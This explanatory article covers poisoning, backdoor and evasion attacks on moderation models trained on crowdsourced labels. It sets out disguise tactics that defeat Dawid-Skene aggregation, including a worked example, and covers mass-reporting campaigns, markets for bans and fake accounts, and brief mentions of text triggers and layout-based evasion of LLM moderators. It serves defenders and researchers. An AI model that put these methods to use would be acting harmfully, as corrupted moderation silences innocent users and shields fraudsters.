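# Poisoning and trigger attacks on moderation models trained on crowdsourced labels

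## From user reports to a trained moderation model

A moderation model is a machine-learning system that sorts posts, accounts, reviews or transactions into categories such as "spam", "fraud" or "normal". Online platforms use these models because billions of users post more than people can read. The model learns its categories from training data, which consists of labelled examples. Ordinary users and paid workers often supply some of the labels, so anyone who can open an account or sign up for labelling work can try to write part of the training data. Deliberately corrupting that data is called a poisoning attack. According to a 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST, the first known case dates from 2006 and misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

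Platforms are handing more decisions to these models. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, June 2026) cited an Axios report that AI already did half of Meta's content review. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, November 2026) relayed complaints from Meta employees that the AI systems miss nuance and wrongly delete posts. Meta replied that its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations.

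Users can still report content and appeal decisions, and Meta compares each new system with its most experienced reviewers before deploying it, according to the company's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*. A Meta executive told an Australian royal commission in July 2026 that the company now relies more on users to report hateful posts and less on searching for them, according to Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at Antisemitism Royal Commission*. Facebook removed about 5.8 million hate-speech items in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, though the executive declined to say how much of the fall came from the new policy.

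### The path of one label

When a Facebook user reports an account for fraud, the report joins a pool that also holds items flagged by models. Software filters and ranks the pool, removes duplicates and passes the rest to thousands of moderators, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook’s redoubled AI efforts won’t stop the spread of harmful content*. A moderator's verdict can lead to a takedown and can also become a training label, according to Facebook (2020), which warned that inaccurate human labels might lead to inaccurate models.

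Reviewers make mistakes, so an operator may ask several people to label the same item and combine their answers into one, a step called label aggregation. Majority vote is the simplest method and the usual one for training data in language tasks, according to *Can we get smarter than majority vote?*, a study of "marginally abusive" tweets. But when three people label an item by majority vote, two who collude decide the result.

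Facebook built a more elaborate system, CLARA (Confidence of Labels and Raters). CLARA uses all the reviewers' answers to estimate how common each category is, the true label of each item, and how reliable each reviewer is. It describes each reviewer's reliability with a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each answer for each true category. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an account is fraudulent, the table needs only two numbers, the chance that the reviewer labels a fraudulent account correctly and the chance that they label a normal one correctly. Facebook requests extra reviews only where CLARA's confidence is low, which reduced the number of reviews by up to 20% compared with majority vote.

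Operators use estimates of each labeller's reliability, called trust scores, to give more weight to reliable labellers and to discount or discard the others. In a tactic called disguise, an attacker can label most items correctly to earn a high score, then deliberately mislabel the few that matter to the attack.

The labels next go into training. Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Entity Classification*, described how Facebook trained a detector for abusive accounts that had slipped past its other systems. Training ran in two stages:

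1. A neural network learned from more than 30 million "approximate labels". These came from automated detection rules, older models and user reports. The network compressed over 20,000 features of each account into roughly a hundred numbers.
2. Smaller models, one for each type of abuse, took those hundred numbers as input and learned from 240,000 labels by human reviewers, who saw hundreds of signals about each account.

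A false report can therefore enter at the first stage, where labels are easy to collect and rarely checked individually. The human labels in the second stage should correct random errors, but coordinated false reports are a greater concern because they could shape the hundred numbers from which the second stage starts.

The detector also needed examples of normal accounts, so the engineers took a random sample of accounts that Facebook had never acted against. An abusive account that escapes detection can therefore end up in the training data as an example of good behaviour, even though nobody lied about it. Academic datasets have a similar flaw. In *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection*, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025) criticise treating deleted accounts as fake and surviving ones as real, because sophisticated fakes survive and real people close accounts for many reasons.

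Once deployed, the model influences its own future training data. Its flags help decide which items reviewers see, and when users appeal its decisions, the reviewers' rulings become training data. Accounts that the model passes get less scrutiny, so they are more likely to count as normal in the next round. Facebook limited this effect by randomly choosing some accounts for expert labelling.

### What an outsider can influence

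Anyone with an account can report other users. An outsider can choose the target, the timing and, with enough accounts, the number of reports, and organised groups have done this on real platforms. However, reports can only be used to accuse, so a fraudster can report an honest competitor but can't use a report to mark an accomplice as normal. Where a human reviews the report, the outsider also doesn't control the verdict.

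Paid annotation works differently because the worker's answer is itself the label and can mark an item as harmful or acceptable. Marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers annotated the more than 14 million images in the ImageNet dataset, draw on an anonymous pool that anyone may join. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) argue in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that colluding workers can hide easily there, since honest workers also vary in quality and submit noisy labels. However, workers usually can't choose freely which items they label. In-house specialists like Facebook's are much harder to influence. Unless outsiders infiltrate the team, they can only affect which accounts the specialists review, through reports and appeals.

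Volunteer ratings are open in the way user reports are, but volunteers can answer in either direction. Examples include drivers' traffic reports on the navigation app Waze and contributors' ratings of notes in X's Community Notes programme. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who wants an empty road and uses many fake accounts to report heavy traffic on it. Volunteers can often choose which items they rate, so the operator has to rely on aggregation and trust scores to limit the harm they can do.

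### A fraud ring and its options

A hypothetical fraud ring runs 200 seller accounts on an online marketplace, takes payments and ships nothing. It wants the marketplace's model to classify these accounts as normal. The ring also uses other fake accounts, known in security research as Sybils, to submit reports, ratings and labels.

A **poisoning attack** changes the model's training data, including its labels, so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. The ring could mislabel everything it sees and ruin the model for everyone. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that simple label flipping may require a large share of the data, and that the damage usually shows up in standard performance metrics. The operator will then look for the cause, so the ring gains little.

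**Targeted poisoning**, which aims to change the decision on chosen accounts and leave the rest alone, suits the ring better. The ring's labellers mark its sellers, and accounts that closely resemble them, as normal and label everyone else honestly.

Targeted poisoning protects only the accounts that the ring chose in advance. A **backdoor attack** produces a model that behaves normally except when an input carries a **trigger**, a pattern that the attacker picks. The ring's trigger could be an odd phrase in the seller's profile or a small group of linked accounts. After a ban, the ring opens new accounts and adds the trigger to them. The first published backdoor, in 2017, used a small patch on images. For text, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists individual words or word fragments, whole sentences and writing styles as triggers. A backdoor demands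 more of the attacker than other poisoning does, because it requires both influencing the training data and later controlling the inputs that carry the trigger.

In a **clean-label attack**, the poisoned examples keep their correct labels. The ring opens some honest shops, puts the trigger phrase in their profiles and ships every order. Reviewers correctly label these shops as normal, so the model learns to associate the phrase with normal accounts. The fraudulent sellers then start using it. An audit of the labels would find no error. NIST reports that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples, but considers them more realistic because the attacker doesn't need to control the labelling.

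An **evasion attack** changes the input to a trained model and leaves the training data untouched. Xu and colleagues describe an experimental spam detector that relied heavily on whether an account posted web links. A spammer who learned this could put the address in a photo instead. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, study evasion by people with ordinary accounts and no access to training data. These users alter the visual layout of harmful text so that humans still understand it but automated moderators let it through. Retraining on clean data removes a poisoned association, but a model trained only on clean data can still be evaded.

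### Measuring an attack

The **poisoning rate** is the share of training examples or labels that the attacker controls. Two other numbers measure the result of the attack. Let *f* be the trained model, *x* an account, *y* its true label, and *T*(*x*) the same account with the trigger added.

- **Accuracy on clean data** is the share of untouched test accounts for which *f*(*x*) = *y*.
- The **attack success rate** is the share of fraudulent test accounts for which *f*(*T*(*x*)) = "normal". For targeted poisoning, which has no trigger, it is the share of the chosen accounts that the model classes as normal.

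The first formula includes only inputs without the trigger, so a backdoored model can score well on it however reliably the trigger works. Jha and colleagues demonstrated this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes. They flipped 1,000 labels, a poisoning rate of 2%, and left the images unchanged. The attack success rate reached 99.4%, while clean accuracy dropped by only 1.8%. Backdoor attacks usually stamp the trigger on the poisoned examples, but here it appeared in none of the victim's training images.

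Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the experiment with 1,500 flipped labels. The attack succeeded on 99.7% of triggered images, and clean accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 92.6% for a model trained on correct labels. An operator with no clean model for comparison would have no particular reason to find 89.5% alarming. When the trigger was a small patch in the corner of the image, however, Dey and Islam measured a success rate of 32.4% in a single run, while the published figure was 99.9%.

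They also point out that the attack success rate can be above zero without any poisoning. A model trained on correct labels classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer, but 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, because it confuses dogs with cats. Similarly, if a fraud detector misses 30% of fraudulent sellers without any attack, a success rate of 35% is weak evidence that the poisoning worked.

Overall accuracy may also fail to reveal targeted poisoning. If the ring's 200 accounts are in a test set of 100,000 and the model misclassifies all of them, accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points. In label aggregation, Tahmasebian and colleagues found that adding targeted attackers lowered accuracy on the targeted items but even raised overall accuracy, because the attackers answered truthfully on all other items. If the operator takes its test labels from the same crowd as its training labels, some of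 the ring's false labels will count as correct answers.

### What the attacker knows and controls

The ring starts with control of its own labels and accounts. It decides what its accounts post, when they act and whom they send requests to. It can also open test accounts and see which ones the platform bans, which is a slow way to query the model.

An attacker can go further by learning the aggregation method, which is sometimes easy. Facebook, for example, published the design of CLARA. Other people's labels are harder to obtain. Tahmasebian and colleagues rank attackers by how much of this they know. A black-box attacker sees only the tasks assigned to its own workers, a gray-box attacker also sees some of the other workers' labels, and a white-box attacker knows the aggregation method and all the labels. A white-box attacker can calculate which false labels will flip the most results while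 keeping its own trust scores high. They doubt that such an attacker is a realistic threat to crowdsourcing applications. Researchers still test against white-box attacks because, as NIST explains, these show how a system performs in the worst case. White-box attacks include adaptive ones, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it.

Published poisoning rates depend on these assumptions. In the basic experiment of Jha and colleagues, the attacker had the training images, trained its own models on them and picked the 1,000 most useful labels to change out of 50,000, or 2%. The attack still worked without full knowledge of the data and the victim's model. But a hired worker labels whatever items arrive, and others may label the same ones. The experiment is therefore no evidence that 2% of a platform's labellers could do the same.

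### Why detectors use account graphs

An account graph is a network whose nodes are accounts, reviews or transactions and whose edges are links between them. An edge can have a direction, as when one account follows another, or run both ways, as in a friendship. Edges can also record that two accounts logged in from the same device or registered from the same internet address. Some detectors summarise the nodes around an account, for example by averaging the age of its friends' accounts, and feed the results to an ordinary classifier. Facebook's detector did this, typically going out two steps from the account and sampling up to 50 neighbours for each feature. A graph neural network instead learns how to combine a node's own features with those of the nodes linked to it.

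Detectors use these links because a position in the network is much harder to fake than a profile. A fraudster can write a plausible biography, now with help from generative AI, and send any number of friend requests, but as Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan stress, the recipient decides whether to accept. Xu and colleagues add that users control how many requests they send but not how many their friends send. They credited their detector with cutting the number of abusive accounts on Facebook by about 27% beyond what other methods caught, and saw no sign of attackers adapting to its features during the evaluation. The argument is weaker when a ring links its fake accounts to one another, because it then controls both ends of those links and therefore part of the evidence the detector uses.

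## False reporting campaigns on real platforms

A false report can cause two harms. In takedown abuse, the platform accepts the report and removes an innocent person's post or account. In training-data abuse, the report or the resulting verdict becomes a label, and a model trained on it misjudges other people's posts and accounts. The fraud ring could report an honest competitor for either purpose. Any takedown would come quickly, and the competitor would notice and could appeal. To make the marketplace's model more likely to flag every shop that resembles the competitor, the ring would have to wait for the operator to retrain the model, and its reports would have to get past any filtering. The affected shops could not trace the problem to a report.

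Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview that draws on Google's experience, names the two harms separately: "model skewing" is polluting training data to shift the boundary between good and bad content in the attacker's favour, and "feedback weaponization" is turning a feedback system against legitimate users and content. In 2017, for example, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its app store rankings. Bursztein classes both as data poisoning, but weaponised feedback is poisoning only when the operator later trains on it, and bad ratings can hurt an app without any training.

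A false reporting campaign meant to take down an account can also corrupt a model's training data if a moderator wrongly upholds the reports and that decision is used as a label. A successful appeal restores the account, but it corrects the label only if the operator updates the training data.

### False "not spam" votes in email

The clearest records of attacks on labels come from email. Webmail users can mark a message as "spam" or "not spam", so spammers who control accounts at the provider can use them to mark their own messages as "not spam".

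Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers used bots and hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages. The false votes led the provider's filters to treat spam as legitimate mail, so the internet addresses that sent it could keep sending for longer. Existing detection mechanisms couldn't catch these votes. The researchers' method, which clusters accounts, flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false-positive rate of 0.17%.

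This is the closest to a documented success, because the votes corrupted labels on a working service, but it doesn't establish that a trained model changed. A filter that simply counts the votes for each sender goes wrong immediately, without retraining. It recovers once the operator discards the false votes, whereas a model that has learned from them keeps the error until the next training run.

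Google has been more explicit that outsiders attacked its training data. According to Bursztein, some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to skew Gmail's classifier by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't explain how Google noticed them, how many accounts took part or whether any attempt changed what Gmail let through.

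Bursztein advises other operators to limit how many training examples each user can contribute, so that a small group can't supply a large share of the data. This limit works against a spammer with a few very busy accounts, and it makes the number of accounts the attacker's main expense. Bursztein also recommends running a newly trained classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic before switching over, since a large difference between their results may reveal an attack.

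### Mass reporting on social networks

Meta defines mass reporting as coordinated abuse of its reporting tools to get accounts or content wrongly taken down. It began developing a policy against the practice in early 2021. Gleicher (2021), in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*, announced the removal of a network in Vietnam. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* for the first quarter of 2022 covered a network in Russia, and its *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) for the second quarter covered one in Indonesia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese operation that targeted users of X and other platforms with false reports.

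| Campaign | Disclosure | Scale | Main targets | How investigators found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Gleicher, December 2021 | Hundreds, sometimes thousands, of complaints; number of accounts unstated | Activists and other critics of the government | Unstated |
| Russia | Meta, April 2022 | About 200 accounts; hundreds, sometimes thousands, of complaints | People in Ukraine and Russia | Internal investigation into suspected inauthentic behaviour in the region |
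| Indonesia | Meta, August 2022 | About 2,800 accounts, Groups and Pages | People in Indonesia, mainly in the Wahhabi Muslim community | Unstated |
| China | OpenAI, February 2026 | Thousands of reports against one X user, by the operators' own count | Dissidents and other critics of the Communist Party | Status reports that an operator asked ChatGPT to edit |

All four campaigns aimed to silence people. The Russian network stepped up its reporting in mid-February 2022, just before the invasion of Ukraine, and chose its targets in a Facebook group of about 50 members that was ostensibly about cooking. Meta's automated systems had caught many of its accounts. The Indonesian network replaced letters with numbers when it posted about its targets, which made the posts harder to find by keyword. Some of its members created fake accounts in the names of real people and used them to report those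 people for impersonation.

The Vietnamese network relied mainly on its members' real accounts and duplicates of them. A defence that only detects fake accounts would miss much of this reporting, because real users with long histories on the platform can also file false reports.

OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account that it linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had used the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". According to the status reports, operators posted abusive replies to Hui Bo, a dissident on X, provoked him into arguing back and then filed thousands of abuse reports against his answers, hoping to trigger X's automated enforcement. They claimed that X restricted his account as a result. OpenAI confirmed that the account was restricted on 29 November 2025, but couldn't confirm that anyone had sent the abuse reports. The user also described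 a campaign that used false reports and more than 50 fake accounts against a pro-Taiwan account, and suggested that AI-generated screenshots had served as evidence for some of the operation's abuse reports.

Reporting campaigns are harder to filter out when they provoke a target into breaking the rules than when they invent violations. If the target's angry replies do break the rules, a reviewer is right to uphold the reports. The resulting labels are accurate, so an audit of them wouldn't reveal the campaign.

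All four disclosures describe takedown abuse, and none of them mentions training. The false reports may still have entered the training data of a model such as Facebook's detector for abusive accounts, which learned partly from user reports. But mass reporting is an inefficient way to poison such a detector, because each label applies to a whole account, so a thousand reports against one activist produce at most one mislabelled account. If a network falsely accused 1,000 people and the system recorded them all as abusive, the poisoning rate among the detector's roughly 30 million approximate labels would be about 0.003%. The rate could be much higher among accounts that resemble the targets, such as political activists writing in Vietnamese, and a model might learn to associate that group with abuse. Meta hasn't published the figures needed to check this. Its *Security* page counts takedowns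 of more than 200 networks since 2017, but that total also includes covert influence operations, cyber espionage and coordinated harassment.

### The market for bans and accounts

People can also pay to have someone removed from a platform. In 2021 Vice found a seller on an underground forum who charged $60 to get an Instagram account banned and claimed to have earned a five-figure sum in under a month. A competitor charged €5 to €30, depending on the target's number of followers. Some victims then heard from people who offered to restore the account for $3,500 to $4,000. One victim found that the account offering this service and the two accounts behind the ban followed one another. In 2023 ProPublica investigated a seller who claimed to have made about $300,000 "just off banning and unbanning pages".

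These services don't always need many reports. The $60 seller told Vice that a single complaint was enough, because it came from a verified account that the seller had altered to look exactly like the target's. Others used software that reports the same account repeatedly. False copyright claims can also take down an account. OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* described how Radio Azattyq, the Kazakh service of Radio Free Europe, lost its Instagram page because of such claims.

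Reports may also have effects short of a ban. AlgorithmWatch's *The Insta-mafia* relayed users' suspicions that Instagram shows the posts of frequently reported accounts to fewer people. The evidence is weak, consisting of one user's experiment and a marketing professional's account of a conversation with a Facebook representative. If the suspicions are correct, this would be a form of takedown abuse that victims can't easily detect or appeal.

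The sellers in these investigations offer bans, restored accounts and software, and none offers to change how a model classifies future content. A customer can check within days whether an account has disappeared, but nobody outside the company could easily verify that a classifier had shifted. Attackers who want to poison a model would more likely buy accounts and do the reporting or labelling themselves.

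Fake accounts are cheap to verify. Most platforms check new users' phone numbers by texting them a code, and vendors with banks of SIM cards sell access to numbers that can receive it. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* presented a year of price data, to July 2025, from a study in *Science*. One verification cost an average of $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and $0.12 for Amazon. The average across platforms was $0.08 in Russia and $0.26 in the United States, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo ID.

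When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the gap came from the type of SIM, because platforms recognise and block many virtual phone numbers. At the worldwide average price of $0.08 each, 1,000 verifications cost $80. If only 21% succeeded and the vendor charged for failures, 1,000 working accounts would cost roughly $380. This estimate is rough because it applies a US success rate to a worldwide price.

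A new account may not last long enough to be useful. Meta reported that its automated systems disabled more than half of one Russian troll farm's fake Instagram accounts soon after they were created. Some of the operation's accounts appeared to come from commercial account farms. Buyers can pay more for accounts with a history. Mantzarlis (2026), in *How much does a TikTok account cost?*, counted more than 2,000 second-hand TikTok accounts for sale in a single WhatsApp group over five months, at prices from 95 cents to $235. If a platform gives established users more weight, the price of an older account is a better guide to the cost of an attack than the price of verifying a new one by text message.

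As a defence, platforms limit how often one account or internet address can act, which gives attackers a reason to acquire more of both. Bursztein considers these limits a major cause of the growth of black markets for accounts and addresses.

### Why platforms disclose so little

Platforms seldom reveal whether they train on user reports. Facebook's description of its detector is a partial exception, but outsiders can't determine from it which of the company's current models learn from reports or how much weight a report carries.

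Operators have a security reason to keep secret how they use reports in training. Bursztein advises them to give attackers who probe a classifier as little feedback as possible, and to delay it. Similarly, an attacker who knew which reports became labels, and when the next training run was due, could plan the size and timing of a false reporting campaign. But secrecy also prevents researchers and regulators from checking whether the operator filters reports properly.

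Even the operator may not know whether an attack worked. To find out, its engineers would have to identify the false reports, train a second model without them and compare the two. False reports are hard to identify when they come from real people's accounts, and a team assigned to remove an abusive network can do so without running this experiment.

None of these disclosures and press investigations documents a successful attack on the training data of a deployed moderation model. Only the two email cases concern labels, and neither includes a comparison of the filter with and without the false votes. The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack could easily go unnoticed or unpublished. Few people may have tried such attacks outside email, since getting someone banned with false reports takes little effort and has a visible result.

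Researchers have therefore had to simulate the attack. In *Personalized Models Resistant to Malicious Attacks for Human-centered Trusted AI*, Ferdinan and Kocoń warn that groups may agree to report a topic as offensive and that an operator may then train a hate-speech filter on those reports. They tested a similar situation with about 58,000 Reddit comments that 82 people had labelled for emotion. In one experiment, they turned 10% to 50% of the labellers into simulated attackers who marked every comment containing certain common words as negative. Models that also learned each labeller's habits withstood the attack better than a standard model, and their advantage grew with the number of attackers. The researchers chose these percentages themselves, and neither Google's nor Meta's disclosures give a measured share of false labels to use instead.

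## How disguised workers defeat label aggregation

An operator that collects several labels for each item can outvote a false one before training a model on it. Researchers have tested this protection mostly by adding simulated malicious workers to real sets of crowdsourced labels. How well it works depends heavily on whether the operator weights all workers equally. Methods that give reliable workers more weight are better at ignoring careless ones, but they also give an attacker a reason to earn a good record.

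### Majority vote

Majority vote gives each item the label most of its workers chose. If four honest workers call a seller "abusive" and a fifth calls it "fine", the attacker needs three false "fine" labels to force a tie and four to win. Every label counts equally, so a good record gives a worker's labels no extra weight.

Collecting several labels per item has theoretical support. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (Cheng and Duchi, 2026) proves that for some learning problems, a model trained on aggregated labels converges on the best possible predictions, while a model trained on the raw labels doesn't. In its model of majority vote, each label is an independent draw from the same distribution, so the vote settles on the most likely answer as the number of labels grows. Colluding workers break that assumption because ten accounts run by one ring all submit the same opinion.

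An operator can also set the threshold for a label above or below half the votes. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) studied malware detectors that learn from the verdicts of antivirus programs. Its labellers were software, so the parallel with human labellers is loose. The researchers crafted files that Microsoft Defender mislabelled, and detectors trained on those labels then misjudged the chosen targets. They also combined 13 antivirus programs under a rule that treats a file as harmless only if all 13 clear it. Under this rule, one false alarm is enough to get a harmless file labelled as malware, but an attacker must fool all 13 programs to get malware labelled as harmless. Similarly, if a platform removed a seller whenever any one reviewer objected, the fraud ring could easily get a competitor removed but would struggle to protect its own accounts.

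### Dawid-Skene

The Dawid-Skene model, which two statisticians published in 1979, estimates the true labels and each worker's confusion matrix together, as Facebook's CLARA does. For a yes-or-no question, the two numbers in worker *k*'s matrix are:

- *αₖ*, the chance of answering "abusive" when the item is abusive
- *βₖ*, the chance of answering "fine" when the item is fine

Another number, *p*, is the share of all items that are abusive. At the start, the operator doesn't know any of these numbers or the true labels. The algorithm begins with a rough guess, such as the share of workers who called each item abusive, and then alternates between two steps.

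**Step 1: estimate the labels.** For each item *i*, the probability that it is abusive is

*ωᵢ* = *p·Aᵢ* / (*p·Aᵢ* + (1 − *p*)·*Bᵢ*)

*Aᵢ* is the probability of getting exactly these answers if the item is abusive. It is the product of *αₖ* for each worker who said "abusive" and 1 − *αₖ* for each worker who said "fine". *Bᵢ* is the probability of getting the same answers if the item is fine. It is the product of 1 − *βₖ* for each worker who said "abusive" and *βₖ* for each worker who said "fine".

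**Step 2: estimate the workers.** Let *xₖᵢ* be 1 if worker *k* called item *i* abusive and 0 otherwise. Summing over the items that the worker labelled,

*αₖ* = Σ *ωᵢxₖᵢ* / Σ *ωᵢ*

*βₖ* = Σ (1 − *ωᵢ*)(1 − *xₖᵢ*) / Σ (1 − *ωᵢ*)

and *p* becomes the average of *ωᵢ* over all items. The steps repeat until the numbers settle, and every item with *ωᵢ* above 0.5 gets the label "abusive".

*αₖ* is the share of probably abusive items that the worker called abusive. A worker who answers at random has almost no influence. A worker who lies every time can even help the operator, because a label from someone who is right 10% of the time is good evidence for the opposite answer.

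None of these formulas contains a verified answer. The algorithm estimates the labels from the workers' reliability and their reliability from the labels, so a worker is rated reliable if they tend to agree with other workers rated reliable. It also assumes that a worker is equally reliable on every item of the same true category. A worker who is honest about 190 sellers and lies about 10 violates that assumption, and the model cannot represent the difference in reliability between the two groups.

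### A vote that two attackers win

Suppose each worker is equally good at recognising abusive and normal sellers, so that *αₖ* and *βₖ* are the same number *a*, and that half of all sellers are abusive. Taking logarithms in step 1 turns the products into sums. Each worker adds a weight of ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) to the answer they gave, and the answer with the greater total weight wins.

Five honest workers have an estimated accuracy of 0.8, which gives each a weight of ln 4, or 1.39. The fraud ring controls two workers who have each used disguise to earn an estimated accuracy of 0.95 and a weight of ln 19, or 2.94. All seven workers label one of the ring's sellers.

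| Answer | Workers | Votes | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Abusive" | Four honest | 4 | 5.55 |
| "Fine" | One honest, two attackers | 3 | 7.28 |

Majority vote gives the correct label by 4 to 3, but the weighted vote overturns it. The attackers' two labels lowered the probability that the seller was abusive from 98% to 15%.

In this example, the correct label would have won if the attackers' estimated accuracy had been 0.8, like everyone else's. The attackers win once their estimated accuracy passes 8/9, or about 0.89. A worker could reach 0.95 by answering 190 of 200 items correctly and lying on the other 10, even if the operator's method counted every lie as a mistake. On a paid labelling platform, the operator would also be paying the attackers for the 190 correct answers.

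The base rate can also help a ring that wants an abusive seller labelled "fine". If only 10% of sellers are abusive, the formula starts from odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "fine", which adds 2.20 to that side. One disguised worker is then enough for "fine" to win, by 6.53 to 5.55. The same base rate makes it harder for a ring to get an honest competitor labelled abusive.

Attackers who succeed in changing a label also raise their own estimated accuracy. In the original example, *ωᵢ* is now 0.15, so step 2 counts 0.85 of a correct answer for each attacker and 0.85 of a mistake for each of the four honest workers. One item has little effect, but over many items the attackers' weights can rise while honest workers' weights fall, which may change labels on items that the attackers never touched.

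### Choosing where to lie

An attacker with a limited number of workers has to decide which labels to falsify. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, wrote this decision as an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses its workers' labels to maximise

(number of items whose aggregated label changes) + *λ* · Σ (*α̃* + *β̃*)

where *α̃* and *β̃* are the reliability numbers that Dawid-Skene assigns to each malicious worker, and *λ* sets how much the attacker values disguise relative to damage. The researchers used *λ* = 1.

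Choosing the false labels is hard because changing even one alters the operator's estimates for everyone, so the attacker has to rerun Dawid-Skene to learn what a plan achieves. Miao and colleagues let each false label be a probability between 0 and 1 and replaced the count of changed items with a smooth function. Their algorithm alternates between simulating the operator's aggregation and adjusting the false labels to increase that function, then rounds each label to a yes or a no. In the resulting attack, malicious workers agree with honest ones on items they are unlikely to overturn and mislabel the more vulnerable items.

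The attack was tested on three sets of labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and had its largest effect on one called Duchenne Smile. In that dataset, 64 workers judged whether 2,134 photographed faces showed a smile of real enjoyment. When 27% of the workers were malicious, the attack changed nearly half of the aggregated labels. Two simpler strategies, answering at random and always contradicting the honest consensus, had little effect.

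In a much smaller attack, two malicious workers changed more than 10% of the results with 500 labels, about 2.7% of the total. Each labelled 250 faces, slightly fewer than the average honest worker. Honest workers probably often disagreed about the smiles, which would let a few malicious labels change many results.

The attack was far weaker on the Sentiment dataset, in which people judged whether tweets about companies were positive. Even when 27% of workers were malicious, it changed at most about 2% of the labels. Each tweet had 20 honest labels, compared with about eight for each face.

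Dawid-Skene also failed to expose the attackers. In a test with 5% malicious workers, it gave them high reliability scores compared with honest workers on all three datasets. Workers who always contradicted the consensus scored very low, and those who answered at random scored about 0.5.

These results assume a white-box attacker. Miao and colleagues suggest that such an attacker could learn the honest workers' labels by eavesdropping on their connection to the server, which would be hard for an ordinary fraud ring. When the attacker could see the honest labels for only some of the items, from 30% upwards, the attack still beat the simpler strategies, but by a smaller margin. In *Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems*, Miao, Li and colleagues applied the idea to networks of people who report sensor readings, with one version that damages results generally and another that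 targets chosen items.

Tahmasebian and colleagues object to counting every changed label as a successful attack, so they measure accuracy against the true answers instead. Dawid-Skene makes some mistakes without any attack, and an attack may happen to correct one.

### Resisting crude attacks and failing against targeted ones

Tahmasebian and colleagues compared eight aggregation methods, none of which works like the matrix factorisation behind Community Notes. They used the Sentiment dataset, which has 1,000 items with 20 labels each, and the Product dataset, which has 8,315 items with three labels each. In Product, workers decided whether two descriptions referred to the same product.

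In the simplest attack, malicious workers gave the wrong answer every time. The two most resilient methods were Dawid-Skene and LAA-S, a neural network that produces a label from all the answers to an item. Dawid-Skene and similar probabilistic models performed well against a few attackers, but their accuracy collapsed to zero once attackers made up more than 40% to 50% of the workers, because the attackers' answers became the consensus and the models treated the honest workers as unreliable.

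The targeted attack reversed the ranking of the aggregation methods. Malicious workers lied about 20% of the Product items or 10% of the Sentiment items and answered all the others truthfully. Dawid-Skene and BCC, another model based on confusion matrices, kept high overall accuracy but did worst on the targeted items. The attackers' truthful answers had raised their estimated reliability, so both models gave their false answers more weight.

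LAA-S and MV-Soft, a version of majority vote that penalises workers for their answers on disputed items, resisted this attack best. Tahmasebian and colleagues say MV-Soft does well because it detects attackers when they form the majority on an item. This seems to conflict with their formula, in which the penalty shrinks as more workers give the same answer. A simpler explanation may be that methods of this kind only reduce or remove the influence of suspicious workers. In the seven-vote example, two attackers with excellent records would still have one vote each, and the seller would still be labelled "abusive".

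The targeted attack needs no inside knowledge, because each malicious worker only has to recognise the ring's items. When attackers were few, it did more damage to the targeted items than an optimised attack with full access to everyone's labels. Tahmasebian and colleagues suggest that the optimised attack trades some damage for concealment, which a small targeted attack doesn't need. Full knowledge was a large advantage in untargeted attacks, where it reduced every method's accuracy to zero with far fewer malicious workers.

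The researchers also varied how often untargeted attackers answered truthfully. Against majority vote, every truthful answer helped the operator. Against methods that estimate workers' reliability, occasional truthful answers made the attack more damaging, but beyond some point they helped the operator more than the false answers hurt. The most damaging rate of truthful answers differed between methods and datasets, so an attacker who doesn't know the method would have to guess.

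The most practical finding for operators is that collecting more labels per item makes both kinds of attack harder. The Product dataset, with three labels per item, was more vulnerable than Sentiment, while the number of items each worker labelled made no significant difference. Attacks concentrated on a few items, such as a ring's effort to protect 200 sellers among millions, are also harder to notice. When attackers targeted a large enough share of the items, Dawid-Skene and BCC recovered some accuracy because the false labels became frequent enough to lower the attackers' estimated reliability.

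### Attackers who pick their items

Most of these simulations assign items to malicious workers at random, whereas volunteers can often choose their own. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, gave the attacker that choice. Their method, SubPac, picks both the items and the labels within a fixed budget. It favours items on which honest workers disagree, because on these items a few votes can change the result and a wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

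The attacker in SubPac doesn't know how the operator combines labels, so they plan the attack against a substitute method and hope the same labels will work against the real one. This is plausible because many methods are variations on a weighted vote. Chen and colleagues showed that majority vote, weighted majority vote and Dawid-Skene all fit one general formula with different weights. Attacks planned against Dawid-Skene, or against a simpler relative called ZenCrowd, transferred best to other methods.

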